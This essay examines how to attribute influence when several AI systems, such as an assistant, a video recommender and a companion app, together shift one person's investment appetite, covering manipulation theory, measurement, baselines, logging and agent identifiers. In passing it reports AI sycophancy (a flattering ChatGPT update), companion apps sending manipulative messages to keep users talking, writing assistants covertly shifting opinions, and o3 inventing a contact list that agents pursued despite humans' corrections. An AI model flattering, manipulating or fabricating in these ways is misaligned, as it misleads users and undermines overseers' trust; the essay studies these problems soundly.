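# Attributing influence when many separate AI systems shape one person

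## How several AI systems can move one person without any of them manipulating

Many people now deal with several AI systems in an ordinary week, and each system can change what a person believes, wants or does. Attributing influence means working out whether such a change has happened, which systems caused it, and how much each contributed. This is hardest when several systems influence the same person in the same direction and each system's behavior is acceptable on its own.

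In an invented case, Dana has some savings and is reluctant to gamble with them. Dana rates their willingness to move the money into one speculative investment at 20 out of 100. Over the next six months, an AI assistant accurately answers Dana's questions about how the investment works, including its risks. Dana watches an explainer video that a recommender put on the home page, then another, and the recommender fills the page with more. Dana also talks about the idea to a companion app, which responds warmly, as it does to most of Dana's ideas. By the end, Dana's rating is 50. None of the systems' messages contains a lie, a false deadline or a concealed advertisement, and none breaks the rules of the product that produced it.

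### What the systems aim at and what they see

An assistant such as ChatGPT answers questions and carries out tasks on almost any subject. According to OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), the company cares more about whether users did what they came to do than about clicks or time spent. It also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly. Return visits are a reasonable sign of usefulness, but flattery can also produce them. The Decoder reported that in April 2025 OpenAI released an update that had won its A/B tests (trials that give different users different versions) because users who had it returned more often. The team in charge of the model's tone had warned that the update was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI soon withdrew it.

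An assistant may also draw on a lot of information about its user. OpenAI says that past chats, saved memories, files and connected email can shape a reply, and that the sources it shows may not cover every factor. On plans with ads, OpenAI may also use signals from a person's wider use of ChatGPT to choose the ads, unless the person turns that off.

A recommender selects and orders items from a large stock. YouTube's *Recommendations* gives the aim as "relevant and satisfying viewing experiences". The system relies mostly on evidence of behaviour, and YouTube lists watch history, searches, subscriptions, likes, dislikes and satisfaction surveys among the main signals. Such a system can record that Dana watched a video about the investment, but it has much less information about why.

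AI search writes an answer to a query instead of listing links, and it can tailor that answer to the person asking. If someone connects the relevant accounts, Google can infer their hobbies and preferred brands from past purchases and photos. In Google's *Personal Intelligence in AI Mode in Search*, an executive describes getting a suggestion for new sneakers from a recently bought brand and buying them immediately. Woodward (2026), in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, announced that Google's assistant could connect Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search. Products owned by one firm may therefore share a fuller picture of a person than separate firms would each have.

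Companion apps offer conversation and something like friendship, and they may learn about moods and worries that few people would type into a search box. *ComBodied Agents* (2026) warns that a companion optimised for engagement or retention may learn to increase dependence. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) reports that some apps frequently send emotionally manipulative messages when users try to leave, and that these messages keep people talking. Dana's app does none of this, but it is agreeable, a milder trait that *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) says may reinforce whatever a user already expresses.

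None of these aims has anything to do with Dana's savings. The assistant discusses the investment because Dana asked, the recommender shows it because Dana watched, and the companion is encouraging because it responds that way to most things. The three products push in the same direction because they all respond to the same person, and perhaps also because two of them run on the same underlying model. No single push has to be strong. Even personalisation has a mixed record. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites some studies in which it added about 3 percentage points to persuasiveness and others in which it added little or nothing.

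### Influence and manipulation

Influence here means any change, good or bad, in a person's beliefs, preferences or behaviour caused by contact with a system. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses. Joel Rudinow proposed a similar definition in 1978, in which the manipulator uses deception or plays on a supposed weakness of the target, as Robert Noggle recounts in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018). Philosophers usually contrast manipulation with rational persuasion, which offers reasons, and with coercion, which leaves the target no acceptable alternative.

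Scholars disagree about whether manipulation must be hidden. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum treat online manipulation as covert influence that exploits vulnerabilities in how people decide. Noggle objects that nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips happen in plain view, and most people would still call them manipulative.

Other philosophers require an intention to manipulate, a requirement that is hard to apply to software. Cardiff University's *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* (2024) gives the example of a designer who wants only a "good" website and lets an automated A/B test keep whichever version performs best. The site may end up with an exploitative design that nobody chose. One can conclude that manipulation needs no intent, that the website does not manipulate, or that it manipulates in some looser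 sense. Michael Klenk proposes that manipulation lies in carelessness about how an influence works.

A definition based on how the influence works can cover the website without settling that dispute, but it leaves Dana's companion as a borderline case. Someone could argue that steady approval exploits a weakness, the wish to be liked. If so, the companion is mildly manipulative, and equally so when it approves of Dana's thoughts about gardening.

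### Four tests that every product can pass

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) identify four features that definitions of manipulation draw on: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. They don't offer a finished definition, but they review how one might test a system for each feature and the problems with those tests.

A system has an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour raises its reward in training. Researchers can look for incentives with a causal influence diagram, a chart that links the system's decisions, relevant facts about the world, and the reward. If a path runs from a decision to the reward through some fact about the user, the system has an incentive to control that fact. For a recommender that maximises its total reward over many steps, one such path runs through the user's future tastes, because some tastes are easier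 to satisfy than others.

The chart can also be drawn with Dana's willingness to invest in the middle. None of the three products earns anything when Dana invests. An auditor could still draw a path to a reward for the recommender, because keen investors probably watch more investment videos. But if training rewards only the next click, that later viewing doesn't count, and the path doesn't reach a reward. Carroll and colleagues add that a system with an incentive may never act on it.

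Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends a behaviour if one can understand it as planning how the behaviour will affect some objective. This definition makes no claim about machine consciousness. Hal Ashton, a co-author of the paper, has proposed criteria for intending a result: the system had alternatives, could observe the result, foresaw that its action would cause it, and benefited from it. These criteria are hard to check without access to a model's internals, but Dana's products appear not to meet the second. The recommender has no access to the savings, and the assistant has no access to the videos. Unless Dana mentions the change, none of the three products can observe the 30-point rise they all contributed to, so none can intend it by Ashton's criteria.

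Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Asking them directly is unreliable, because people misunderstand the systems they use and the question itself can prompt a yes. A proxy is to check whether they understand how the system operates. Dana would do quite well on this check, knowing that the home page follows viewing history and that the companion is designed to be friendly. But Dana hasn't noticed that three products have kept returning to one subject for six months, a pattern that none of the products is concealing because none has information about it.

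Carroll and colleagues consider a counterfactual definition of harm from Richens and co-workers, under which an action harms a person if the person would have been better off, on balance, without it. By this definition almost no single video or reply harms Dana, who would have ended up in almost the same place without it. Whether a whole product harms Dana depends on what replaces it, which could be a random feed, a chronological one, a competitor's service or nothing at all. It also depends on whether more appetite for risk is bad for Dana, who may have been too cautious at 20. Carroll and colleagues regard such judgements as unavoidably value-laden.

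So all three products can pass all four tests while Dana's rating climbs from 20 to 50. The tests mostly concern how and why a system influences someone, and influence that is unobjectionable at every step can still add up to a large change.

Experiments with real people also suggest that the amount of manipulation poorly predicts the amount of influence. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies run at Google DeepMind with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Some participants read cards slanted towards one side of a question. Others talked to a language model with a covert goal of persuading them. In one condition, the researchers instructed the model to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. In the other, they gave no such instructions and told it not to deceive.

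In one task, which resembles Dana's situation, participants divided an imaginary sum, $1,000 in the American version, between a steady fund and a risky one, then did so again after the conversation or the cards. Both versions of the model changed people's allocations more than the cards did. The manipulative version was better at strengthening people's existing leanings, but the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they reversed them. On public policy, the only subject where the researchers counted manipulative cues, these appeared in 30.3% of replies with the instructions and 8.8% without them. The two versions still did not differ significantly in their effect on beliefs.

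These results apply only partly to Dana. Even the milder model had a hidden goal, which Dana's products lack, and each participant had one conversation with one system. In the health task, the milder model strengthened people's existing views less than the cards did. The studies do, however, undermine the practice of using the number of manipulative messages to measure how far somebody has moved.

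Checking the products separately can also miss how their effects combine. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) argues that components within an AI supply chain can amplify or cancel one another's effects, and that audits of each component miss this. Dana's products do not form a supply chain, so the argument applies only by analogy. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes a closer case, in which several systems decide independently, each is slightly unfair, and the unfairness compounds because the same people keep getting treated worse. Simulated users may not solve the problem either. As *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (2026) points out, personalised systems adapt to whoever is using them, so a test account with no history may never get the replies that Dana gets.

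### Harms that accumulate

In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) use the term accumulative AI risk for risk that develops through repeated exchanges, their order, their persistence or the feedback between them. Their example is a person who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply acknowledges the distress, offers a plausible reading and avoids prohibited content. Over many sessions, though, the assistant may keep endorsing the same account while it learns which explanations the person accepts. They present this as an illustration and do not claim that every system behaves this way.

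They name three difficulties that make such harms easy to overlook. One is observability. A reviewer can copy and inspect a dangerous answer, but a gradual shift in someone's confidence doesn't leave as clear a trace. In Dana's case, the traces are split across three places.

Influence is hard to attribute because people bring their own beliefs, needs and relationships to a conversation. If someone becomes more isolated while using an assistant, the assistant may have contributed, the isolation may have led them to use it, or both. Dana may have opened the first video because a friend had just made money.

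Measuring influence means choosing which outcome to track, for how long, against what baseline, and how much variation counts as meaningful. Tests of single outputs mostly don't require these choices. Averages can hide harm to a minority of people, but a careless search for harmed subgroups can produce false positives.

Li and colleagues use the term "trajectory neglect" for underestimating harms that depend on a history of AI use. It arises when assessors concentrate on vivid catastrophes, isolated outputs or identifiable incidents. They warn specifically against concluding that a system is safe for sustained use because a sample contains no unacceptable reply. Sampling longer conversations does not help if the assessor labels only the final answer.

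They propose evaluating histories, but their main example involves a single assistant, and Dana's case would require going further. The companion's developer could read all six months of its conversations and find a supportive app and a user with a new hobby. The recommender's developer would find someone who likes finance videos.

Li and colleagues also say that repeated use is not in itself harmful. People often seek advice because they want to change, and a useful assistant may leave them more confident or less lonely. They also discuss a four-week experiment by Fang and colleagues that assigned people to different chatbot modes and types of conversation. The assigned conditions made no significant difference to the measured outcomes, but people who chose to use the chatbot more tended to fare worse. The experiment did not randomise the amount of use, so heavier use could equally have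 been a result of people's problems or a cause of them. An assessor therefore has to specify an adverse outcome and then examine how AI use relates to it. Otherwise, Dana's 30 points could just as well have come from learning about investing.

### Change, cause and responsibility

The case raises three questions that need different kinds of evidence: whether Dana changed, what caused the change, and who is responsible for it. An investigator who starts with blame will probably look for a manipulative message, and Dana's records do not contain one.

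Finding out whether Dana changed requires evidence about Dana. Dana may have answered 20 on a gloomy day and 50 on a cheerful one, and inspecting the products would not reveal that.

Finding the cause means comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Dana's change could be real but not caused by AI if, say, the investment doubled in price and every newspaper covered it. Alternatively, each product could have contributed to the change, and their combination could have had an additional effect.

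Causing a change in someone is not enough to make a person responsible for it; they must also have breached a standard of conduct. A good tutor changes a student's beliefs without doing anything wrong. But Carroll and colleagues insist that designers remain responsible for the safety of systems that behave unpredictably, so showing that a product had no intent does not clear the people who built it. It is harder to say whether anyone is responsible for the combined effect of small contributions that are each acceptable, and proving what caused the change would not settle that question.

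## Establishing that a person has changed, and from what baseline

Before anyone can say that Dana changed, they have to say in what respect. The change might be in a belief, such as how likely Dana thinks the investment is to lose money, or in a preference, such as willingness to take the risk. It might also be in a habit, such as how often Dana checks the price, or in reliance on AI, such as whether Dana still makes decisions about money without consulting the assistant. These can change separately. For example, Dana could understand the risks better and also be keener to take them.

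*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) sorts preferences into four layers: short-term wants, instrumental goals (actions chosen as means to something else), identity, and abstract values such as security. Dana's rating probably belongs with the instrumental goals. It could rise from 20 to 50 without any change in how much Dana cares about security, if Dana has come to see the investment as a way to gain security. A finding that Dana no longer cares about security would be different and more serious.

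### Fixing the outcome in advance

The investigator should choose the outcome, the wording of the question and the dates of measurement before opening any system's records. People change in many ways over six months, and someone who has already read the companion's conversations can easily pick a change that fits them. Checking ten unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, also creates about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. It makes sense to name one main outcome, here the willingness rating, and treat a few others as secondary.

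Dana should then answer the same question at regular intervals, not only right after using one of the products. But Kanwal and Tran review evidence that framing, question order and the form of the answer all change the preferences people express, and conclude that asking is itself an intervention. A weekly question about a speculative investment, for example, might keep Dana thinking about it. Mixing it with unrelated questions would help, as would asking the same questions of the people the investigator compares with Dana.

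Reliance is harder to measure with a single rating. In *Psychological Competence as a Missing Dimension in AI Evaluation*, Economides, Sacher and colleagues (2026) want evaluators to ask what an interaction does to the user, and suggest tracking confidence, decision quality and cognitive autonomy with validated psychological scales. They don't propose a particular test, but a crude one would be for Dana to explain the investment's risks without help every month or so.

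### Changed choices, unchanged opinions of the AI

An experiment on financial advice suggests that an AI can change people's views even if they don't especially trust it, so asking them what they think of the AI isn't enough to rule out influence. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026), 240 American investors ranked three pharmaceutical stocks, discussed them with an AI and ranked them again. The data came from real companies with their names removed, and several rankings were defensible. The AI argued for a ranking that the researchers had assigned in advance.

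For half the participants, the AI tied its arguments to their values and to circumstances such as their job, income and age. Separately, for half the participants, it matched its manner of speaking to their personality. The recommendation and the evidence stayed the same throughout. Of the people who received tailored arguments, 59.2% changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% of the rest. Their odds of moving further towards the AI's ranking were roughly twice as high.

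Rahman and colleagues detected no effect of personal context on seven evaluations, which covered the quality and correctness of the advice, the AI's intelligence and likeability, two kinds of trust, and willingness to return. But people did report that the AI influenced them more when it had personal context, with an average rating of 5.20 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.46 without it.

The choice of outcome mattered even among measures of the decision itself. Participants also rated their likelihood of investing in each stock from 0 to 100, a scale much like Dana's. On average, these ratings shifted in favour of the AI's top stock over its bottom one by 27.6 points with personal context and 27.4 without. A scale like Dana's can therefore show that people have changed without showing what one feature of a system added. The study also doesn't show how much of the shift the AI caused,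 because every participant talked to an AI and some would have changed their ratings anyway.

The experiment also shows the danger of choosing an outcome after seeing the results. Matching people's conversational style seemed to make them more likely to change their ranking (53.3% did, compared with 40.8% otherwise), with a p-value of 0.044. The p-value is the chance of a difference at least that large if style matching has no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Someone who reported only this outcome could have claimed a discovery, but when Rahman and colleagues corrected for the number of outcomes they had tested, the p-value rose to 0.351.

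All of this happened in one conversation of at most ten minutes, with an AI that had a position to defend. The conversation doesn't show how long the new rankings lasted.

### Changes in what comes to mind

What a person thinks about can also change before their conclusions do. The evidence comes from writing assistants that suggest the next phrase. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an experiment in which Maurice Jakesch asked more than 1,500 people whether social media is good for society. People whose assistant was biased to one side were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with that side, and significantly more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion.

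In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) reexamined the logs to see how this happened. They analysed 1,291 sessions, 462 of them without AI, and sorted the suggestions and essays into 20 topics. They also interviewed 19 new participants who had just used a similar assistant, replaying each session as they talked. The assistant ran on GPT-3, now a very old model, and offered text whenever the writer paused for about two seconds.

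On average, writers with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it. The odds that an essay mentioned a topic were about four times as high (3.97) when the writer had seen at least one suggestion on it. When Bhat and colleagues counted only the words people had typed themselves, the odds were still 1.65 times as high. Counting only accepted suggestions would therefore understate the assistant's influence. Some interviewees wrote rebuttals of suggestions they had rejected, on points they might not otherwise have raised.

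Most interviewees felt in control because they could reject or edit anything. One had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Another denied any influence because they had turned some suggestions down.

Bhat and colleagues say that their work is not strictly causal. The odds ratios need particular care, because the assistant responded to what people had just typed, so a writer already heading towards a topic probably saw more suggestions about it. The comparison between groups is firmer evidence, because the original experiment assigned people to a favourable or a critical assistant. Their essays leaned towards the topics that their assistant favoured.

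Later work found the same shift in attitudes on other issues. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026), led by Sterling Williams-Ceci, reports two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people, whose stated attitudes moved towards the assistant's position. According to Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*, participants were unaware that their attitudes had changed, and explaining the assistant's bias to them before or after the task did not reduce the shift.

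The investors sensed some of the influence on them but the writers mostly didn't, so Dana's own account is weak evidence either way. It would be worth asking Dana an open question, such as what they might do with their savings, and recording whether the investment comes up at all, since six months earlier it might not have.

### How an adopted belief spreads

If Dana has taken on a new belief, its effects may show up in matters that none of the conversations were about. In *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026) suggest how this could happen. They define belief offloading as using an outside resource to form, maintain or revise a belief, whether or not the person means to. They distinguish it from delegation, in which someone has an AI collect the arguments but still decides for themselves.

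On their account, offloading begins with uptake, when the person adopts a belief partly because of how the AI presented it. In formation, the person reasons or acts on the belief, and acting on it strengthens it. In integration, the belief persists and guides the person in other settings. The change may then cascade, because beliefs are connected to other beliefs, evidence and perceived norms. Changing a central belief will affect more of these than changing an isolated one.

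Their example is a newcomer to Cambridge who asks a chatbot where to buy groceries. It suggests Waitrose, an upmarket chain. The newcomer keeps shopping there and gradually comes to identify with a "posh" group, although based on their own values they would have chosen the cheaper ALDI. Similarly, Dana might go from believing that the investment suits people like them to believing that ordinary saving is for the timid, an idea that none of the three systems mentioned.

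This paper is conceptual and has no data on how often cascades occur. The boundary between offloading and ordinary testimony is also blurry. Guingrich and colleagues separate the two partly because the AI frames a claim in a way the person would not have produced alone, but a good teacher does that too. Uptake is also a causal claim, and no questionnaire about Dana can establish it.

The later stages are easier to check. The investigator can include a few related beliefs among the secondary outcomes, look for actions that presuppose the new belief, and ask again some months later. A question on something unrelated, such as Dana's views on gardening, would also help. If that rating rises by 30 points too, Dana may have just started giving higher numbers.

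### Telling change from noise

Two answers from the same person will usually differ a little even if nothing has happened. Psychotherapy researchers ran into this problem because a group's average improvement does not reveal whether any particular client got better. Jacobson and Truax (1991), in *Clinical Significance*, set out a test for individuals, the reliable change index:

reliable change index = change ÷ (SD × √(2 × (1 − reliability)))

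The standard deviation (SD) measures how widely scores vary between people. Reliability measures how consistent the scores are on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means no random error. The typical error in one score is SD × √(1 − reliability). A change is the difference between two scores, each with its own error, so its typical error is √2 times as large.

Suppose Dana's scale has an SD of 15 and a reliability of 0.84. The typical error in a single answer is 15 × √0.16, or 6 points, and the typical error in a change is about 8.5 points. If errors follow a normal bell curve, 95% of changes caused by noise alone will be within 1.96 × 8.5, or about 16.6 points, in either direction. Dividing Dana's 30-point change by 8.5 gives an index of about 3.5, well above the cut-off of 1.96.

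A change of 4 or 6 points caused by one system would fall below this test's cut-off. Blampied (2022), in *Reliable change and the reliable change index*, calls such changes "indeterminate", which is more accurate than calling them zero. Several systems could each change Dana's score by less than the cut-off and together produce a change that exceeds it. A company that finds no reliable change from its product in any individual user therefore has not shown that the product has no effect.

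Asking more often helps. If Dana answers eight times at the start and eight at the end, and the errors are independent, the threshold for the difference between the two averages falls to about 5.9 points. Even then, a true change of 6 points would exceed it only about half the time. The errors probably won't be fully independent, because people remember their last answer.

The index's accuracy depends on the figures that go into it. Blampied stresses that the error of a scale depends on the people and circumstances in which researchers measured it. Researchers also disagree about which kind of reliability to use. Many use internal consistency, which is how closely the answers to a questionnaire's items correlate. Dana's scale has only one item, so the investigator needs test–retest reliability, which compares answers from the same people on two occasions. If that were 0.60 instead of 0.84,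 the threshold would rise to about 26 points. Dana's 30 would still exceed it, but only by about 4 points.

How Dana came to the investigator's attention also matters. Noise alone would produce a 30-point rise in only about 2 people in 10,000. But a firm that screened a million users would find about 200 such people even if none had really changed.

Passing the test also doesn't make a change important. Jacobson and Truax judged importance separately, roughly by whether a client's score had moved from the range typical of troubled people into the normal range. Dana's case has no obvious equivalent, because enthusiasm for a speculative investment has no healthy range to compare against.

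### What would have happened anyway

Dana's rating might have risen without any AI. Kanwal and Tran list many ordinary reasons preferences shift, including age, scarcity, bodily states such as hunger, and the effects of earlier choices. The price of the investment may also have gone up. So the investigator needs a comparison group of people with similar savings who began about as cautious as Dana and used none of the three products over the same six months.

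Suppose their ratings rose by 6 points on average. Subtracting this from Dana's 30 leaves 24 points to explain, and the baseline at the end of the six months rises from 20 to 26. Blampied describes a precedent in neuropsychology, where some researchers subtract a control group's average gain from each patient's change because patients tend to do better on a memory test the second time, after practice. Dana's remaining 24 points still give an index of about 2.8, although the index would be too low to pass if the scale's reliability were only 0.60.

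The 6 points are an average, and individual non-users will have changed by different amounts. The reliable change index accounts for measurement error but not for this real variation. If the non-users' changes had a standard deviation of 12 points, Dana's rise would be two standard deviations above their average, and roughly one non-user in forty would have risen at least as much. Dana's rise would still be unusual, but much less so than an index of 2.8 suggests.

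Finding suitable non-users is difficult too. People who avoid AI may be wary of new things in general. Their ratings would then rise less than Dana's for reasons unrelated to the products, and 24 would be too high. Or they may have friends who use the same products and talk about the investment, in which case the 6 points would include some indirect AI influence and 24 would be too low. Either way, 24 is the change left to explain, and how much of it the systems produced can be determined only with a causal design.

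### Which changes would Dana endorse?

Even if the systems caused all 24 points of the change, Dana might be glad of the change, so the investigator needs a standard for telling welcome changes from unwelcome ones. The standard could be Dana's earlier preferences, her later preferences, or what she would think after informed reflection.

The argument for using earlier preferences is that Dana formed them before the three systems had any effect, so the systems cannot have produced the approval. But this standard would count much learning as bad influence. If Dana answered 20 because they wrongly believed the investment was a fraud, correcting that belief would count against the assistant. Dana's caution also had a cause, perhaps a parent who lost money, and it isn't more authentic just because it came first. The standard works better for deeper commitments than for ratings. If Dana had said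 at the outset that they would never risk the rent money, it would be reasonable to judge the later choice by that commitment.

Later preferences belong to the person who now has to live with the decision and who probably knows more about it. Overruling them in favour of a view that Dana has abandoned looks paternalistic. But people who have been successfully influenced tend to approve of the result. Kanwal and Tran cite experiments in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, especially when their original preferences were weak. One of the writers whom Bhat and colleagues interviewed could see that they had drifted from a neutral position and was fine with it. If we judge by later preferences, a system that converts someone completely does better than one that leaves them with doubts.

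The standard of informed reflection is what Dana would think after learning the relevant facts, seeing how the change came about and having time to consider it. Kanwal and Tran include reflective endorsement among their conditions for acceptable influence, along with a sound basis in evidence and limits on manipulation. This standard can distinguish learning from drift. If Dana wants to invest because they understand the odds and can afford the loss, seeing a list of the videos recommended to them over six months shouldn't change their mind much, but it might weaken enthusiasm that depends on having seen the investment every day.

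The objection is that someone has to choose and present the facts, and the presentation can change the answer. Knowing about an influence doesn't necessarily undo it either, as the failed warnings in the writing experiments showed. Dana's approval after seeing the videos could be a considered judgement or the same influence persisting. Guingrich and colleagues add that people may experience a belief as their own yet be unable to explain why they hold it. So Dana should have to give reasons and answer the best case against them.

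Informed reflection still seems the best of these standards, mainly because an investigator can reduce its weaknesses. They could ask Dana at the start which kinds of change would be welcome. At the end, someone with no stake in the result could go through the history with Dana, argue for caution, wait two weeks and ask for the rating again. If it fell from 50 to 35, Dana might be keeping the knowledge but rejecting some of the enthusiasm. But the rating could also vary by 15 points by chance, so Dana would have to give it more than once.

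## Gathering a record of every system's contact with the person

Dana's rating rose 24 points more than the average for comparable people who used none of the three products. Before estimating how much of that difference the products caused, an investigator needs to know what each one showed Dana, when, and what Dana did next. Nobody has all of this, because the three companies keep separate records and Dana remembers only some of it.

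### What one entry should contain

The basic unit of the record is the exposure, one contact between Dana and one system. Here is an invented entry for an evening in the fourth month.

| Field | Dana's entry | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 12 May 2026, 21:07 to 21:31 | Video company, Dana's phone |
| Product | Video recommender, home page of the phone app | Video company, Dana's phone |
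| Model version | Ranking model of 9 May | Video company |
| Running instance | Session 7f3a | Video company |
| Operator | The video company, which also built the ranking model | Anyone |
| What it showed | 12 videos, with the investment in positions 1, 3 and 4 | Video company, Dana's phone |
| What it ranked out of sight | 488 other videos, including one at position 31 about people who lost their savings | Video company, if it keeps the list |
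| Sponsorship | None declared | Video company, advertisers |
| Stored memory used | 11 videos about the investment that Dana watched in the previous 30 days | Video company |
| Dana's response | Opened the first video, watched 19 of its 24 minutes, closed the app | Video company, Dana's phone |

Dana never scrolled to position 31. The recommender probably put the warning video there because Dana seldom watches warnings. Without that row in the record, an investigator might assume that the site had no such video.

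The model version matters because a product can change while its name stays the same. During an A/B test, two users can get different versions on the same day. If Dana's companion became more agreeable in the third month, the investigator would want to compare the ratings before and after the change. The operator needs its own row because it may differ from the model's developer. A small firm might run the companion on another company's foundation model, and the two companies would keep different logs.

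An entry about stored memory should include where the memory came from. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes what can happen when this information is missing. In 2025, four AI agents were organising an event when one of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts. It asked another agent to look up the list, and that agent created an empty file with a suitable name. Every agent that later found the file treated it as proof that the list existed. They searched for the list for four days, although humans repeatedly told them it did not exist. Reid and colleagues suggest labelling shared files with who created them and on what evidence. Dana's assistant could make a similar mistake on a smaller scale if it saved "interested in high-risk investments" after a single question and used the note in forty later replies.

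The record should also include what Dana was shown but ignored. An ignored video title could still have put the investment on Dana's mind, just as rejected writing suggestions could still have influenced the people who saw them. Suppose Dana opened the home page five times a day for 180 days and saw 12 videos each time, for a total of 10,800 recommendations. If Dana watched 150 of them, the viewing history would leave out more than 98% of what the recommender showed.

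### Four ways to get the record

| Source | Completeness | Reliability | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Providers' logs | Potentially every field, but for one product only | Systems write them at the time, but the provider has an interest in the result | Cheap for the provider, slow and perhaps expensive for anyone else |
| Dana's own data exports | Mostly what Dana typed, watched or liked, with few details of ranking or models | The provider chooses the fields, and Dana can delete items first | Little money, some waiting |
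| Capture on Dana's devices | Whatever appeared on the screen, from every product, but nothing behind it | Independent of the providers, with gaps when Dana uses another device | Software, storage and a lot of exposed private life |
| Data that other people donate | Nothing about Dana | The same gaps as exports, and volunteers may be unusual | Recruitment, consent and secure storage |

Providers' logs are the only source for several of the fields, but they may not last. According to *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), a deployer, the company that runs an AI system and serves it to users, can see everything that goes in and out but may choose not to store it. Some providers offer business customers a no-logging option, and under one such arrangement Google kept logs for only 72 hours. An investigation that covers six months should therefore start by asking each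 provider to preserve the logs it still has.

Exports can reach back to a time before anyone suspected a problem. Capture on the device starts only when somebody installs it, and by then Dana's rating may already have climbed. Dana may also behave differently while the software is recording. (The same software could warn Dana as things happened, which would make it a guardian agent.)

Donated data are useful for comparison. If several hundred people with similar viewing histories saw the investment on their home pages about as often as Dana did, the recommender was not showing it to Dana unusually often, though it could still have influenced all of them. People who volunteer their data may be more curious about AI, or more suspicious of it, than people who don't.

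For Dana the best combination is probably exports for the past and device capture from now on, with requests to the providers for the fields that neither can supply. Overlapping the export and the capture for a couple of weeks helps show how much the export misses. If the device recorded 80 exposures in that time and the export contains only 60 of them, the export for the earlier months is probably missing about a quarter as well. The investigator will also need to convert all timestamps to one time zone, because the order of events matters and the files may use different ones.

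### How agent identifiers work

Suppose Dana asks the assistant to find an explainer, and the assistant searches the video site. The assistant logs an outgoing search and the site logs an incoming one, but nothing connects the two records. The site may count the search as Dana's own. Agent identifiers could fix this. Chan, Ezell and colleagues describe them as labels that show whether an AI agent took part in an interaction, and possibly which one.

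Anyone designing an identifier first has to decide what to label. The label can be a watermark in an image or a line of text in the header of a request to a website. Chan and colleagues suggest that significant outputs, such as purchases, may particularly need labels. This makes sense for fraud, but it fits Dana's case badly. If the assistant moved Dana's savings, the transaction would carry a label, but the forty conversations that made Dana want to move them might not.

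The next decision is who can read the label. For a payment, the reader could be the bank, the other party or the company that provides the connection to the bank. Other AI agents may need to read it too. In Dana's case, the obvious readers are Dana and whoever Dana asks to investigate, and a label that only businesses can see would be little use to them.

The designer also has to choose how specific the label is. It could show only that some AI was involved, or point to a particular running copy. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose the second. They compare it to an aircraft's tail number, which leads to that aircraft's maintenance history as well as information about its type. Their identifier has one part for the system and one for the instance, which is roughly one chat session. Starting a new chat or regenerating a reply creates a new instance, but reopening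 a saved chat should keep the old identifier. If the provider changes the underlying model, the system part should change.

Dana's forty chats with the assistant would therefore have forty identifiers, most of them with the same first half. These would help an investigator put the conversations in order and notice a change of model. But the basic definition of an instance leaves out memory, which lets one chat affect the next. The proposal also focuses on systems that resemble digital assistants, so Dana's recommender would probably have no identifier.

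### What an agent card adds

An identifier is only a string of characters, and Chan, Ezell and colleagues call the information that can be attached to it an agent card. The card can describe the underlying system, including test results, earlier incidents and whether it is a modified version of another model. It can also describe the particular instance, including its goal, the tools it can use and whether a person or another agent started it. Finally, it can name the user, the developers and the company supplying the computers.

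For Dana, the most useful item would be the system's dependencies. If the assistant's card and the companion's card listed the same foundation model, the investigator would have a reason to look for a common cause of the two systems' behaviour.

Cards can be wrong or out of date. Chan, Kolt and colleagues point out that by April 2024 OpenAI had released several new versions of GPT-4 without updating the system card, the document that describes the model's tests and risks. They also note that an attacker could alter a genuine ID on its way to the reader, forge one in someone else's name, or attach a genuine one to a different instance. Encryption and digital signatures can guard against these attacks, but a correctly signed card may still contain mistakes.

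### Why a login token is not enough

When Dana signs in to the video site, the site issues a token, a string that the app sends with each request to show that it may use Dana's account. The companion app has a token from a different company, and neither token refers to the other. As Chan and colleagues explain, such tokens usually identify a user or device within one service and can't identify the same AI system across several. User accounts only separate one person's activity from another's, so if Dana and two AI systems all use the video account, the log may show all three as one person.

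The account may not lead to a legal identity either. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) note in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that some services can trace an action only to a pseudonym. Tracing is harder when agents start other agents, because OAuth, the usual standard for letting one application act on a user's account in another, typically works over a single step. Huang, Narajala and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI*, give the example of a user who asks one agent for a financial plan. That agent starts a second to analyse the market and a third to reduce tax. If the third opens a file it had no right to see, OAuth doesn't provide a clear trail of who gave it what authority.

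### What was in place by late 2026

AI agents do not consistently identify themselves. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) examined the public documentation of 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. For 21 of them, it found no documented practice of disclosing by default that the agent is an AI. Seven agents published stable names and network addresses that a website could check. Six identified themselves as ordinary Chrome browsers and connected from home or local addresses. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically.

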